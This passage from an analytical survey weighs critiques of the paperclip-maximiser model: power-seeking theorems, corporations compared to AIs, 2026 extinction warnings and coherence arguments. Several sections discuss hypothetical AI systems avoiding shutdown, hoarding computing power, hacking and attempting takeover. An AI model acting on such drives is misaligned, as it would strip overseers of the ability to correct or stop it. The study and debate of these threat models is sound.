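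In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an early mathematical model that shows the role of this indifference clearly. In Thorstad's summary, they divide the universe into regions, and an agent adds up the utility of all the regions and can move resources between them. Roughly, they find that the agent does not mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and that it prefers to drain any region if it can gain more utility by using the resources elsewhere. Suppose the timber from a forest would add 3 units of utility at a factory. If the agent assigns no value to the forest, it cuts the trees down. If it values the standing forest at 5, it maximises utility by leaving them alone. Thorstad concludes that such a result is more about how an agent trades one value against another than about instrumental convergence.

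Thorstad also suspects that the models depict AIs as both too wise and too foolish, able to defeat humanity but unable to appreciate the reasons against doing so. He notes that existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. He accepts that an AI might fully understand that something is wrong and not be moved by it, as orthogonality allows, but he objects that people who predict catastrophe usually assume this lack of motivation when they need to argue for it.

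### Counting the goals that favour power

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem that seemed to formalise instrumental convergence. They used Markov decision processes, Bellman's model of sequential choices, and asked which actions are best under most of the reward functions an agent might have.

In a toy version, an agent can go left, which leads to state A, or right, which lets it pick state B, C or D. The rewards for the four states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties practically never happen and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Going right is best whenever B, C or D has the highest reward, which happens with probability 3/4.

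The result does not depend on any particular distribution. Four different rewards can be arranged over the four states in 24 ways. The highest reward is on A in 6 of them and on B, C or D in the other 18, so three times as many arrangements favour going right. Turner and colleagues generalised this reasoning to larger problems with a suitable symmetry. If A represents shutdown and B, C and D represent things the agent can do while running, most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown.

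They also defined a state's power, roughly, as how well an agent starting there could do on average across reward functions. If the rewards in the toy case are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that must end in A can expect 0.5. An agent that can take the best of B, C and D can expect 0.75. (This happens to be the same number as the probability above, but it measures something else.)

The theorem is correct, but the odds depend on how we describe the outcomes. If the differences among B, C and D do not matter to the agent, all three have the same reward and the odds fall to even. The odds also fall to even if going left leads to a room with three useless buttons and we count pressing each button as a separate outcome, since each route then has three outcomes. As with the traveller Maurice, somebody must decide what counts as an outcome before the mathematics can be applied.

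Companies do not draw reward functions at random, and Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the designers. We want to know what will happen given the choices they actually make. If they reward the agent for going left, it is best to go left every time. A defender can answer that the theorem shows how many ways there are to get the reward wrong. Thorstad responds that this shows at most that designers should use some judgement, and that anyone who thinks they will fail has to argue for it. He also points out that Turner and colleagues established a tendency to keep options open and avoid shutdown, which is very different from a tendency to take power over people.

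Turner developed different reservations. He had at first defended studying optimal policies, the rules of action that earn the most reward. He argued that researchers often train agents with algorithms proven to reach such a policy eventually, so anyone whose design was unsafe at the optimum needed a strong reason to expect training to stop somewhere safe. A critic replied that human brains are nowhere near the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproduction, and that nobody would predict human behaviour by working out what that arrangement would do. Turner later wrote that the critic had been right and that ignoring the point had made his own work much less useful. He still thought the theorems had something interesting to offer about a system that plans with an internal utility function, although they cannot show whether training produces such a system.

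### What random desires make rational

Gallow's essay, which he later published in revised form as *Instrumental Divergence*, tests Bostrom's list in a similar way. He supposes that we know nothing about a superintelligence's desires, represents them by a randomly chosen function that gives each possible world a number, and asks which choices that function makes rational. For any two actions whose expected consequences differ, he proves that infinitely many such functions make the first preferable and infinitely many make the second preferable. His test therefore depends on how probable each preference is.

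He finds three biases. The first is towards choices that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can bring about any world it likes for certain, or take a gamble among those worlds. The gamble's expected utility is an average of the worlds' utilities, so it can never be higher than the utility of the best world. The second bias is towards keeping one's present desires, as Bostrom predicted. The third is towards choices that leave the agent more choices later, which resembles what Turner and colleagues found. He finds no bias towards survival, greater intelligence, new technology or resources. He concludes that if the agent's desires are random, we should give no better than even odds that it will choose any of these.

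Gallow argues that having more choices later is not the same as having power. Suppose an AI can have either a box of thirty different pens, from which it may keep one, or a power station that it can only leave running. If each final result has an independent random value, the box is the better choice 30 times out of 31, but few people would call choosing it an attempt to gain power.

The even odds for resources, however, depend on most random desires having no pattern. An agent with such desires might rank a world with seven paperclips above a world with six, and rank a world with eight below both, so it has no general use for more metal. The goals people give to machines, such as winning more games, making more money or curing more patients, are much more regular, and more resources usually help with them. Omohundro limited his claim to agents whose goals benefit from extra resources. Gallow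 has shown that rationality alone does not make an agent acquisitive, but we can infer little from his result about how acquisitive an AI would be with a goal that companies are likely to choose.

Some goals remove the drives. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, and one that destroys itself so that a more capable AI with the same goals can take over. The page treats these cases as rare, which is reasonable for goals of the form "as much as possible", but a designer could deliberately give an AI the goal of using few resources.

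### The dispute in late 2026

In October 2026 a writer who posts as Arepo went further than Gallow. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) argues that the thesis belongs to a class of sweeping predictions, made before there was any evidence, that have rarely come true. Arepo thinks it is defined so vaguely that it may never have implied a definite prediction, and that on the best available reading it models AI behaviour poorly. Arepo also thinks that AI safety researchers still rely on it heavily when they predict AI takeover, and criticises its use to explain an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Arepo adds that too much attention to such scenarios may even do harm by justifying warlike and nationalistic feeling.

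The word "incoherent" is too strong. Bostrom's phrase "a wide range of final goals" is vague, but Turner and Gallow each replaced it with something exact and obtained definite results, though these were weaker than Bostrom's conclusion. Defenders also argue that some convergence must exist, because if no skills or strategies were useful for many different goals, every system would have to specialise in a single goal and general intelligence would be impossible. This argument is persuasive about learning and planning, but it gives much less reason to expect that an AI would seize a power grid.

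Arepo's complaint about poor predictions also doesn't rule out AIs seeking power for other reasons. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, suggests that a model could acquire the tendency from reinforcement learning, or from the character it takes on in training, without working out that power would serve any further goal. Such a model might be very good at hacking but very bad at judging whether a hack would advance a larger plan. It could then take dangerous steps towards a takeover that had no plausible chance of success, and Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from rational power-seekers. If he is right, an AI caught hoarding computing power would not by itself confirm Omohundro's argument, because it might have picked up the habit in training without reasoning that the computers would help it achieve a goal.

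## From 2017: the objection that the maximiser is a portrait of capitalism

The disputes about instrumental convergence concern what a rational machine would do. In December 2017, two science-fiction writers asked why anyone had imagined such a machine. Both thought the paperclip maximiser resembled the companies of Silicon Valley.

### The strawberry picker and the start-up

Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts from an example Elon Musk gave *Vanity Fair*. An AI tasked with picking strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and eventually destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang writes that most people find this absurd but a surprising number of technologists don't, perhaps because they are used to companies that behave the same way. He says every start-up would like to grow exponentially, destroy its competitors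 and become a monopoly. He cites Facebook's old motto, "Move fast and break things", and Uber, which recruited drivers with new cars by persuading people with poor credit to take out car loans, then deducting the repayments from their earnings.

Chiang thinks superintelligence is such a vague idea that Silicon Valley could just as well have imagined a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems nobody can follow. Instead, it imagined "no-holds-barred capitalism". He sees the same lack of outside control in the imagined AIs and in technology companies. People who predict these AIs say that no off-switch would stop them, and the companies grew on an almost unregulated internet.

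The strawberry picker also lacks insight, which psychologists define as recognising one's own condition, as when a mentally ill person knows that she is ill. Chiang used to find it odd that a machine could solve problems no human could but never ask whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations don't ask this either. He thinks the people who run them are capable of insight, but under capitalism they aren't rewarded for using it and are expected to let the market decide what "good" means. He wants companies to recognise the consequences of their behaviour, though he doesn't ask them to abandon capitalism.

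As an argument about machines, the appeal to insight conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Suppose the AI does consider whether it should plough up Paris. If its utility is the number of strawberries it picks, it will still approve the plan, however well it understands that people would object. To reach the answer Chiang expects, it would have to care about something besides strawberries, or revise its goals by some standard outside its utility function. People seem able to do both. Chiang thinks any human-level mind would be able to as well, but he gives no argument that a machine couldn't be brilliant without that ability.

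### Corporations as slow AIs

Later the same month, the second science-fiction writer spoke to a congress of hackers in Leipzig. Charles Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of the talk, calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". They are artificial, the law treats them as persons, they have goals, and they can replace any of their human parts, including the chief executive. The comparison was not new. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) had argued that the risk of a robot takeover was very small, but that people already shared the planet with artificial intelligent agents in the form of corporations. *The UFAI among us*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the comparison inside the community most worried about AI. ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI".)

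Stross adds a version of instrumental convergence. One company may exist to make electric cars and another to brew beer, but both need revenue. Without it, they go bust or a bigger company takes them over. Some companies also secure their revenue by changing the rules. Stross describes how carmakers, oil companies, road builders and insurers together shaped laws and towns around the car, while road accidents came to kill about 1.25 million people a year. He grants that regulation has made cars much safer, but it often arrives late, and industries sometimes capture the agencies meant to control them.

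### Two arguments with opposite implications

Boing Boing (2017) welcomed the talk but combined two ideas that need different evidence. The first is that corporations show what happens when people build "machines" to pursue a single kind of growth above all moral considerations. The second is that tycoons project their fears about their own businesses onto computers.

The argument from projection has three premises. First, the technologists who fear a maximising AI have run or admired companies that stop at nothing. Second, they expect AI to behave that way because they behave that way themselves, not because they have found reasons to expect it. Third, nobody else has good reasons to expect it either. If all three are true, the fear is evidence about technologists but not about AI. The argument would be weaker if the idea began outside that business culture, if it followed from premises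 unrelated to companies, or if ruthless founders were not afraid. Chiang himself gives Mark Zuckerberg as an example of such a founder, calling him "pretty complacent about AI". He uses the example to show that the fear is probably genuine and not a ploy to distract the public from Facebook.

The argument from corporate behaviour, which is closer to Stross's, has different premises. They are that companies pursue money regardless of what else they damage, that companies are more capable than the individuals who oppose them, and that neither the law nor their own staff can reliably stop them. Its conclusion is that dangerous maximisers already exist. Companies that gave up profit and survived would be evidence against it, as would regulators who succeeded in restraining companies.

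This second argument supports the maximiser model. If corporations do behave this way, they are a real example of what Omohundro predicted, and he had made the comparison himself. An economist's reply, Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), pointed out the problem the day after the essay appeared. Someone who thinks the fear of AI is absurd, and blames it on tycoons' experience of corporate power, should also argue that corporate power is less real than it seems, but Chiang argues that it is real and growing.

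### Alexander's reply

In January 2018 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He accepted the resemblance. Evolution relentlessly favours reproduction, capitalism favours money and politics favours electability, so he expected a future AI with a goal of its own to have something in common with them. He wrote that the people at Facebook know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to use that knowledge. Similarly, a superintelligence might understand human values and ignore them.

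Alexander rejected the conclusion that AI is no threat because of this resemblance. Stars run on fusion, and a fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, but nobody infers that stars are the "real" fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. Because the two share a mechanism, the existence of stars is, if anything, a reason to think fusion plants are possible.

He also distrusted the diagnosis of projection. When a patient says that her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist may decide that she hates them herself, then learn that the husband has been abusing them. Anyone who looks for resemblances can find them. Alexander parodied the method by explaining black holes as the invention of superstar physicists who suck up money that should go to the arts, and he gave similar explanations for nuclear chain reactions and DNA. Since the method "debunks" things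 that exist as easily as things that don't, we cannot use it to determine which AIs are possible.

Finally, he argued that Chiang had the history wrong. The theory came from Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago at the time, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. He added that Hollywood celebrities campaign against global warming, yet nobody concludes that the warming is a projection of their guilt over Hollywood's record of sexual harassment. The dates mostly favour Alexander, since the paperclip maximiser goes back to 2003 and its mathematics to wartime game theory and economics. Writing from the left in *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, Villarreal (2025) agrees that the movement began among isolated teenagers on internet forums, not ambitious Silicon Valley professionals.

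None of this shows that a superintelligence would be a dangerous maximiser. A reader complained below the post that Alexander hadn't answered Chiang on the substance, and Alexander replied that he would when Chiang made a substantive argument. The reader then pointed to Chiang's claim that superintelligence could equally well take almost any form. Other readers answered that if every form is equally likely, most are probably unsafe, and that even the reclusive mathematician might want to use our atoms to build itself a bigger brain. The first answer requires a way of counting forms, which is the same difficulty that Turner's theorem faces. The second relies on instrumental convergence, so Gallow's and Thorstad's objections apply to it.

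Several readers thought Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only to introduce the subject. If so, he commits no fallacy, but he also offers no objection to the maximiser model. That reading is hard to reconcile with his remark that the fears need not "reflect a real threat".

### When the origin of a belief matters

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief because of where it came from, when its origin has no bearing on whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream was not evidence for the ring, but chemists later found plenty. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, likens today's hopes for AI to the Renaissance alchemists' dream of endless wealth and youth. The likeness may explain why those hopes are appealing, but only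 examining the technology can show whether it can fulfil them.

Origins do matter when someone asks us to take a belief on trust. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is as dangerous as Musk says, and then learns that a famous founder is frightened of it. If 90% of founders would be frightened in a world where the danger was real, and 30% in a world where it wasn't, her estimate should rise to

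(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

Now suppose that founders project their own ruthlessness onto AI, so that 90% of them would be frightened in either world. Their fear is then no longer evidence, and her estimate stays at 20%. It doesn't fall to zero, because projection discredits only the founders' testimony, not the rest of the evidence. Chiang's diagnosis, if correct, is therefore a good answer to "Musk is worried, so you should be too", but it doesn't affect Omohundro's argument, which a reader can check without trusting anybody.

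### What holds a company to profit

Whether companies already are maximisers is a factual question that depends on what makes them pursue profit. Blix and Glimmer (2025), in *Why We Fear AI*, describe two pressures. Investors soon replace a chief executive whose company earns less than they expected. A company that accepts a lower rate of profit also loses ground to its competitors, until it goes bankrupt or is bought. Executives therefore say that if they don't do something, someone else will. Blix and Glimmer call the result a "will without a willer", because the drive for profit looks like the will of the board although no member of the board is free to want anything else.

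Omohundro's machine has an internal goal. It would keep pursuing paperclips even if it had no rivals and no owner, and it would resist attempts to change the goal. A company's pursuit of profit depends much more on outside pressure. For example, a cement maker might be able to switch to a cleaner process at a cost of 4% of its revenue. If competition had reduced its profit to 3% of revenue, it would make a loss by switching when its rivals didn't. If it had a monopoly and a profit of 20%, it could switch and still keep 16%, provided its investors accepted the lower profit. Competition therefore constrains dominant firms such as Google, Facebook and Amazon least, and these are the firms that worry Chiang most. Villarreal objects to Blix and Glimmer on similar grounds. He argues that capitalists who face little competition can decide together whether to invest, and that in recent decades they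 have often chosen not to, contrary to the supposed logic of capital.

Even a company that maximised profit perfectly would not act like the paperclip machine. Suppose a firm is a country's only maker of paperclips. Each box costs 20p to make, and the price is 100p minus 1p for every thousand boxes on sale. If the firm makes 40,000 boxes, it sells them at 60p and earns £16,000. If it makes 80,000, the price falls to 20p and it earns nothing. The firm stops at 40,000, where its profit is highest, whereas a machine that valued the boxes themselves would make at least 80,000 and then borrow money to make more. There is no limit to the profit the firm seeks, however, so it may also start making other products, such as staples.

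Chiang overlooks this difference when he says that Facebook's goal is to show people advertisements. His evidence is that it didn't offer a paid version without them. Digitopoly replies that Facebook presumably didn't expect users to pay more than the advertisements earned. If so, it would have dropped the advertisements for enough money, which an advertisement maximiser would never do. Digitopoly also argues that scrutiny from competition authorities forces the big technology companies to hold back, though it gives no figures for how much.

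Real companies also fall short of maximising profit. Stross concedes that they have "multiple agendas", among them expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge. Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing, found that people at every level of a bureaucracy settle for good-enough solutions and keep reformulating its goals as they work, a finding that Farrell and Shalizi (2026) draw on in *AI as Social Technology*. According to *The UFAI among us*, corporations pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly, so a board that wanted only profit might still not learn how to get it.

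Companies are not especially good at surviving either. By Stross's figures, a typical company in the S&P 500 index lasted 60 years in the 1950s and now lasts less than 20. A company's end can sometimes benefit its shareholders. If they expect it to earn them £100 million and a rival offers £120 million, a board that serves them will sell, even if the rival plans to close the company.

Companies also lack the abilities that make the imagined maximiser frightening. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* answers that they are, but only in a limited sense. They come closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, although he reserves the term for systems far more powerful than any present group of people. They also depend on employees who can strike, leak documents or refuse an order. The history of companies shows that organisations can gather resources and lobby against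 control without anybody intending harm, but it is much weaker evidence for a single mind that sacrifices everything to one goal.

### Mistaking capital for a mind, or taking it for one

Blix and Glimmer use the pressure for profit to explain why the paperclip story grips people. They think marketing explains some of the alarm about AI, but not why it affects people with nothing to sell. They argue that we imagine the future from experience, and that the only technology that has so far seemed to have a will of its own is technology owned as capital. An oil well, for example, has to extract oil only if it has to earn a return. When chatbots began to produce fluent text, people also imagined an author with intentions behind it. Blix and Glimmer suspect that we have merged the two illusions into a superintelligence that wants to expand for ever. On this reading, the drive to expand in the paperclip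 story comes from the pursuit of profit, not from intelligence.

This may explain why the story has been popular since chatbots became common, but it doesn't explain the story's origin, because Bostrom told it in 2003, when no machine could hold a convincing conversation. The suggestion is also more about the story's audience than about the model. Villarreal, who sympathises with the book's politics, complains that it never takes seriously the many arguments that persuaded people in AI safety. Even if everything Blix and Glimmer write about capital is true, Omohundro could still be right about machines that rewrite themselves.

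The British philosopher Nick Land had already reversed the comparison by describing capital as an artificial intelligence alien to humanity. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a study of his work, traces this idea to sources including Kant and the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, whose ideas led him to picture capital as a technological system that keeps accelerating. Unlike Blix and Glimmer, who think people mistake capital for an intelligence, Land thinks the growth of markets and the growth of machine intelligence are the same process.

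Land also rejects what *Artificial Will* calls the "orthogonalist" school of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He doubts that a superintelligence would keep serving a goal as trivial as paperclips, and expects it to pursue its own growth in intelligence as an end. Like the maximiser with an arbitrary fixed goal, this picture needs an argument that machines would develop in this way, and calling capital intelligent does not provide one. One can take the prospect of a runaway economy seriously without accepting Land's metaphysics. In Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander imagined companies automating first their workers and then themselves, until the economy mined resources and conquered territory with no people involved.

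### AI as a social technology

Stross treats companies as agents to understand AI. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that neither companies nor AI models are agents. In their account, people tell stories in which markets and states want things because these systems are hard to think about, and people now do the same with language models. A language model condenses an enormous body of text, much as a market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number. Somebody who asks a model for help with a job application is therefore drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

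Farrell and colleagues allow that future systems may be more like agents, and they count the ability to "design novel goals" among the things that agents can do. An expected-utility maximiser with a fixed utility function would lack that ability, however dangerous it was. Their argument is about large models themselves, and it applies less clearly to the software agents that companies now build by letting such a model choose a series of actions and see the results.

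Farrell and Shalizi address the maximiser more directly. They trace the "rationalism" that dominates debate within AI to an assumption that people and machines are rational agents in strategic competition. They prefer to start from Simon's view that minds are limited and need institutions to cope with a complex world. They also state that language models "are not, in fact, optimizers". An optimising algorithm adjusts a model's parameters during training, but the finished model is not that algorithm. The distinction is sound, and it means that a model's goals can't simply be inferred from how it was trained. It doesn't settle whether training can produce a model that pursues goals.

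Their other objection is that optimisation cannot determine how to weigh goals that have no common measure. During the Second World War, the American War Production Board had to balance the needs of the army against those of civilians, and no calculation could determine how much weight each should get. The delivery robot in the earlier example had the same problem until somebody decided how much punctuality was worth. This is a strong argument against handing a bureaucracy over to AI in the hope of objective decisions. It is less reassuring about a dangerous maximiser, which could act on arbitrary or foolish weights as efficiently as on wise ones.

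### The extinction warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could escape human control and cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Critics on the left again linked such fears to capitalism, but most of them wrote about how the warnings help sell AI. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls the warnings "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. The warnings add to hype because a product that might end the world sounds worth a vast investment. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that the threat of apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published that October, describes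 extinction as a story that the industry has imposed on the public.

Ball has a point when he complains that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. A reader who believes in a 10% risk only because Hubinger named that figure should care about the culture in which he formed it. But Ball's own examples don't fit the idea that the industry imposed the story. Bostrom and Hawking were academics, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely about the dangers. Ball says the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the probabilities, so his case, like Truthdig's, is not an argument against the maximiser model.

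Other writers on the left thought suspicion of the companies was a reason to take the danger seriously. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips replied to the charge of criti-hype and called for organised labour and state regulation to confront the risks together. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why "ruthless private companies" have so much power over the future. A company under pressure from investors might release an unsafe machine whether or not it was a maximiser.

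Seymour does go beyond motives. He doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but he thinks their theory confuses two meanings of "goal". In his view, a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. Researchers attribute goals to it because doing so predicts its behaviour, and a goal in this sense is only a regularity in what the model does. But Bostrom's argument requires goals that are real causes, since a wrong goal is supposed to produce others, such as avoiding shutdown.

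This is the difference between fitting a utility function to a system's past choices and finding one inside it that causes those choices, and Seymour is right that a convenient description cannot make a machine resist anything. But a goal can be a real cause without the "interiority" and "subjectivity" that he says language models lack. Turning a thermostat from 18 to 21 degrees makes the heating come on. A chess program that searches for checkmate often plays to capture the opposing queen first, because that makes checkmate easier, and it does so without feeling anything. Seymour's objection would succeed if nothing inside a trained language model worked in a comparable way, and only studying the models can show whether anything does.

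## From 2018: whether consistency forces an agent to maximise expected utility

Eliezer Yudkowsky defends the maximiser model by arguing that an agent whose choices don't maximise expected utility wastes things it values, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would avoid this waste. If he is right, the model fits any very capable AI, however it is built. There would then be no need to examine the AI's internal workings, and it would hardly matter which discipline the model came from. Since 2018 critics have attacked each step of this argument.

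### The argument from exploitation

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky asks why an AI should care that expected utility is popular with academics. His answer starts with dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another one open to the agent would do better in some respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other. Suppose Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. If she likes apples at all, she is worse off, however much she likes oranges. She gave 4 apples for each orange, then got back only 2 apples for one orange and 3 for another. If she had set one exchange rate and refused any worse trade, she could not have lost fruit in this way.

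The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose he spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one child and turns down ten dialysis machines that would each cost $100,000 and save three lives. He could have saved 30 people with the same money. To avoid such waste, he has to act as if a life had one price, say $500,000. Yudkowsky adds that Robert need not have any price in mind, and may even think it taboo to set one.

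A similar argument applies to probabilities. Suppose someone believes that a coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. If she bets on her beliefs, she will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 on heads and 70p for a ticket worth £1 on tails. She will then have spent £1.30 to receive £1, however the coin lands.

Yudkowsky thinks a large family of theorems supports the same conclusion. He says consistency doesn't determine what an agent should value, and he describes utilitarianism as a separate philosophy. He also accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But he predicts that people won't be able to spot a powerful AI's inconsistencies, because any they could spot would already be gone. Omohundro's argument relied mainly on the machine repairing itself, while Yudkowsky's also works if training or competition removes the inconsistencies.

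### A utility function for twitching

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known objection in 2018 in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He imagines a robot that does nothing but twitch. Write *h* for everything that has happened so far and *a* for an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The robot's total utility is the sum of these numbers over time. If it twitches left, left and right, it scores 3, whereas twitching left three times would have scored 2. Any other behaviour would score less than what the robot actually does, so the robot maximises its utility. We can construct such a utility function for anything that acts, including a chess program or a thermostat.

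This makes Yudkowsky's conclusion useless as a prediction. Suppose an engineer is about to switch off a machine and wants to know whether it will stop her. The recipe supplies a utility function for a machine that would grab her hand and for one that would stay still, so she can't learn which kind she has from a proof that it maximises expected utility. Adding that advanced AIs avoid exploitation doesn't help. Nobody can exploit the twitching robot either, because it doesn't seem to want anything it could lose.

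Shah points out that the axioms don't supply the goals that Omohundro's argument assumes. He makes a similar reply to the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. A function of the kind he describes might wrongly assign 1 instead of 0 to a history in which he stubs his toe, and that slight error would be almost harmless.

He denied only that we can infer goals from intelligence alone, since a robot might contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on its twitching. He agreed that nobody would build such a robot. People may well build machines that pursue goals, but that is a claim about people, and one has to argue for it separately.

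Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, traces the problem to the word "coherence". In decision theory, the word describes how an agent's preferences fit together at one moment, including preferences about choices the agent will never face. Yudkowsky applies it to what an agent visibly does over time. To extend the axioms to behaviour over time, we have to decide what counts as an outcome, and Ngo considers two possibilities.

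If an outcome is the whole history of the universe, no behaviour is incoherent. An agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return may prefer histories that contain the round trip. If an outcome is the state of the world at one instant, the agent seems to have wasted $150. But this second definition excludes some sensible goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one instant may not show whether this happened, because the records of earlier readers may have disappeared. The second definition also doesn't strictly prove that the agent is incoherent, because the agent returns to San Francisco slightly older and with memories of the trip, which makes this a new state of the world.

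Ngo concludes that the claim has content only if we sort outcomes by the features that people find important, and the axioms don't tell us which features those are. He later added a note that he was no longer confident in his two definitions but stood by the post's general argument.

For many machines, we can make a fair guess at which features are important. If a company trains a program to make money by trading, and the program pays $150 to end up with the shares it started with, nobody will suggest that the trades were worth making for their own sake. The argument from exploitation has force in this case, but it works because we already know that the program is meant to make money.

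Some of the later dispute has therefore been about a stronger claim. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* uses "strong coherence" to mean that a system maximises one fixed utility function over states of the world. It argues that people and other animals don't fit this description, because their values influence their decisions differently in different contexts. A reply, *contra strong coherence*, predicts that the AI that kills or saves humanity will fit it, because for an agent able to run commands on a computer, some action produces the most expected paperclips. Such an action does exist, but that doesn't show that anybody will build a machine that looks for it.

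### Pressure from inside

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thought that people had concluded too much from Shah's objection. Shah had shown that any behaviour is possible for a maximiser. But we mostly want to know which behaviours are likely, and an argument can show that some are more likely than others without ruling any out.

She mainly argues that coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences and beliefs as well as its behaviour. She imagines an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the mornings. Shah's recipe gives a utility function on which this was the best possible series of purchases. But if the assistant really has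 something like a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then its own preferences give it a reason to change.

Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars, one enjoying the view and the other unable to agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second car to move once the couple in it settle their argument.

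An agent may remove such conflicts itself, its makers may remove them, or more consistent rivals may replace it. Grace expects the result to resemble the original agent but waste less. If the agent used to treat a red ball as worth anything from 10 to 15 blue ones, it will probably settle on about 12. It is unlikely to acquire an unrelated goal, such as riding dolphins or performing one exact sequence of twitches. It will then pursue its rough original goals more steadily, so in most cases it will become more goal-directed.

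She doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people still choose inconsistently in Allais's lottery problem after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. The pressure may not exist at all for a system without preferences. She also leaves open whether a truly inconsistent creature should, by its own standards, want to become consistent.

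Ngo replied that nobody had explained what these internal preferences are. Characters in computer games die when their health points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about health points, but a surgeon would learn nothing from them about how to build an artificial liver. He thought utility was a similar abstraction, and that we don't yet know how it relates to what happens inside a mind. Shah accepted that pressure of this kind could turn weak goals into strong ones, but said he had been disputing the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals.

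Ngo's complaint is a fair comment on the theory, but Grace's argument doesn't need a full theory. The quarrelling couple have a conflict even if we can't describe it in terms of neurons. Her argument is weaker where it assumes that a system will respond to a loss by making its preferences consistent. The gym assistant could instead adopt a rule against ending up with a more expensive plan that offers less. That would prevent this particular loss and remove the pressure to become consistent, but leave its other preferences as muddled as before.

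### Options that an agent cannot compare

Shah and Ngo argued that it is too easy to count as maximising expected utility. A second objection is that, once we have fixed the outcomes, an agent can fail to maximise expected utility and still lose nothing. This objection concerns completeness, the axiom that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

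Suppose Mina has to choose between a job in Lisbon (A) and a job near her parents (B). They differ in so many ways that she prefers neither. Now let A+ be the Lisbon job with an extra £500 a year. She prefers A+ to A, but she still has no preference between A+ and B. She therefore wasn't exactly indifferent between A and B, since any improvement to A would then have made her prefer it to B. No utility function over the jobs fits her preferences either, because B would need the same utility as both A and A+, although A+ must have more than A.

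A recruiter might exploit this. Mina holds an offer of A+. He proposes that she swap it for B, and then that she swap B for A. She has no objection to either swap, and she now has the Lisbon job without the £500. Johan Gustafsson discusses a money pump of this kind in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, where he defends completeness as a requirement of rationality.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that the recruiter can't count on Mina to accept the swaps. Her preferences only permit them, whereas Maurice, the traveller with circular preferences, wanted every swap he paid for. Mina can protect herself by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A+, she refuses A and keeps B. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred A to B.

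Thornley showed that the rule can't leave her with only options worse than something she gave up, as long as she knows which offers are coming, plans ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. She would foresee that outcome and keep the better option. If she doesn't know which offers are coming, we can blame any loss on her ignorance rather than her preferences.

Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume this one. Thornley concluded that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not address exploitation, and the bets on the coin constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. Shah objected that it is easy to prove that circular preferences lead to losses. Thornley agreed, but that theorem doesn't apply to Mina, because her preferences aren't circular.

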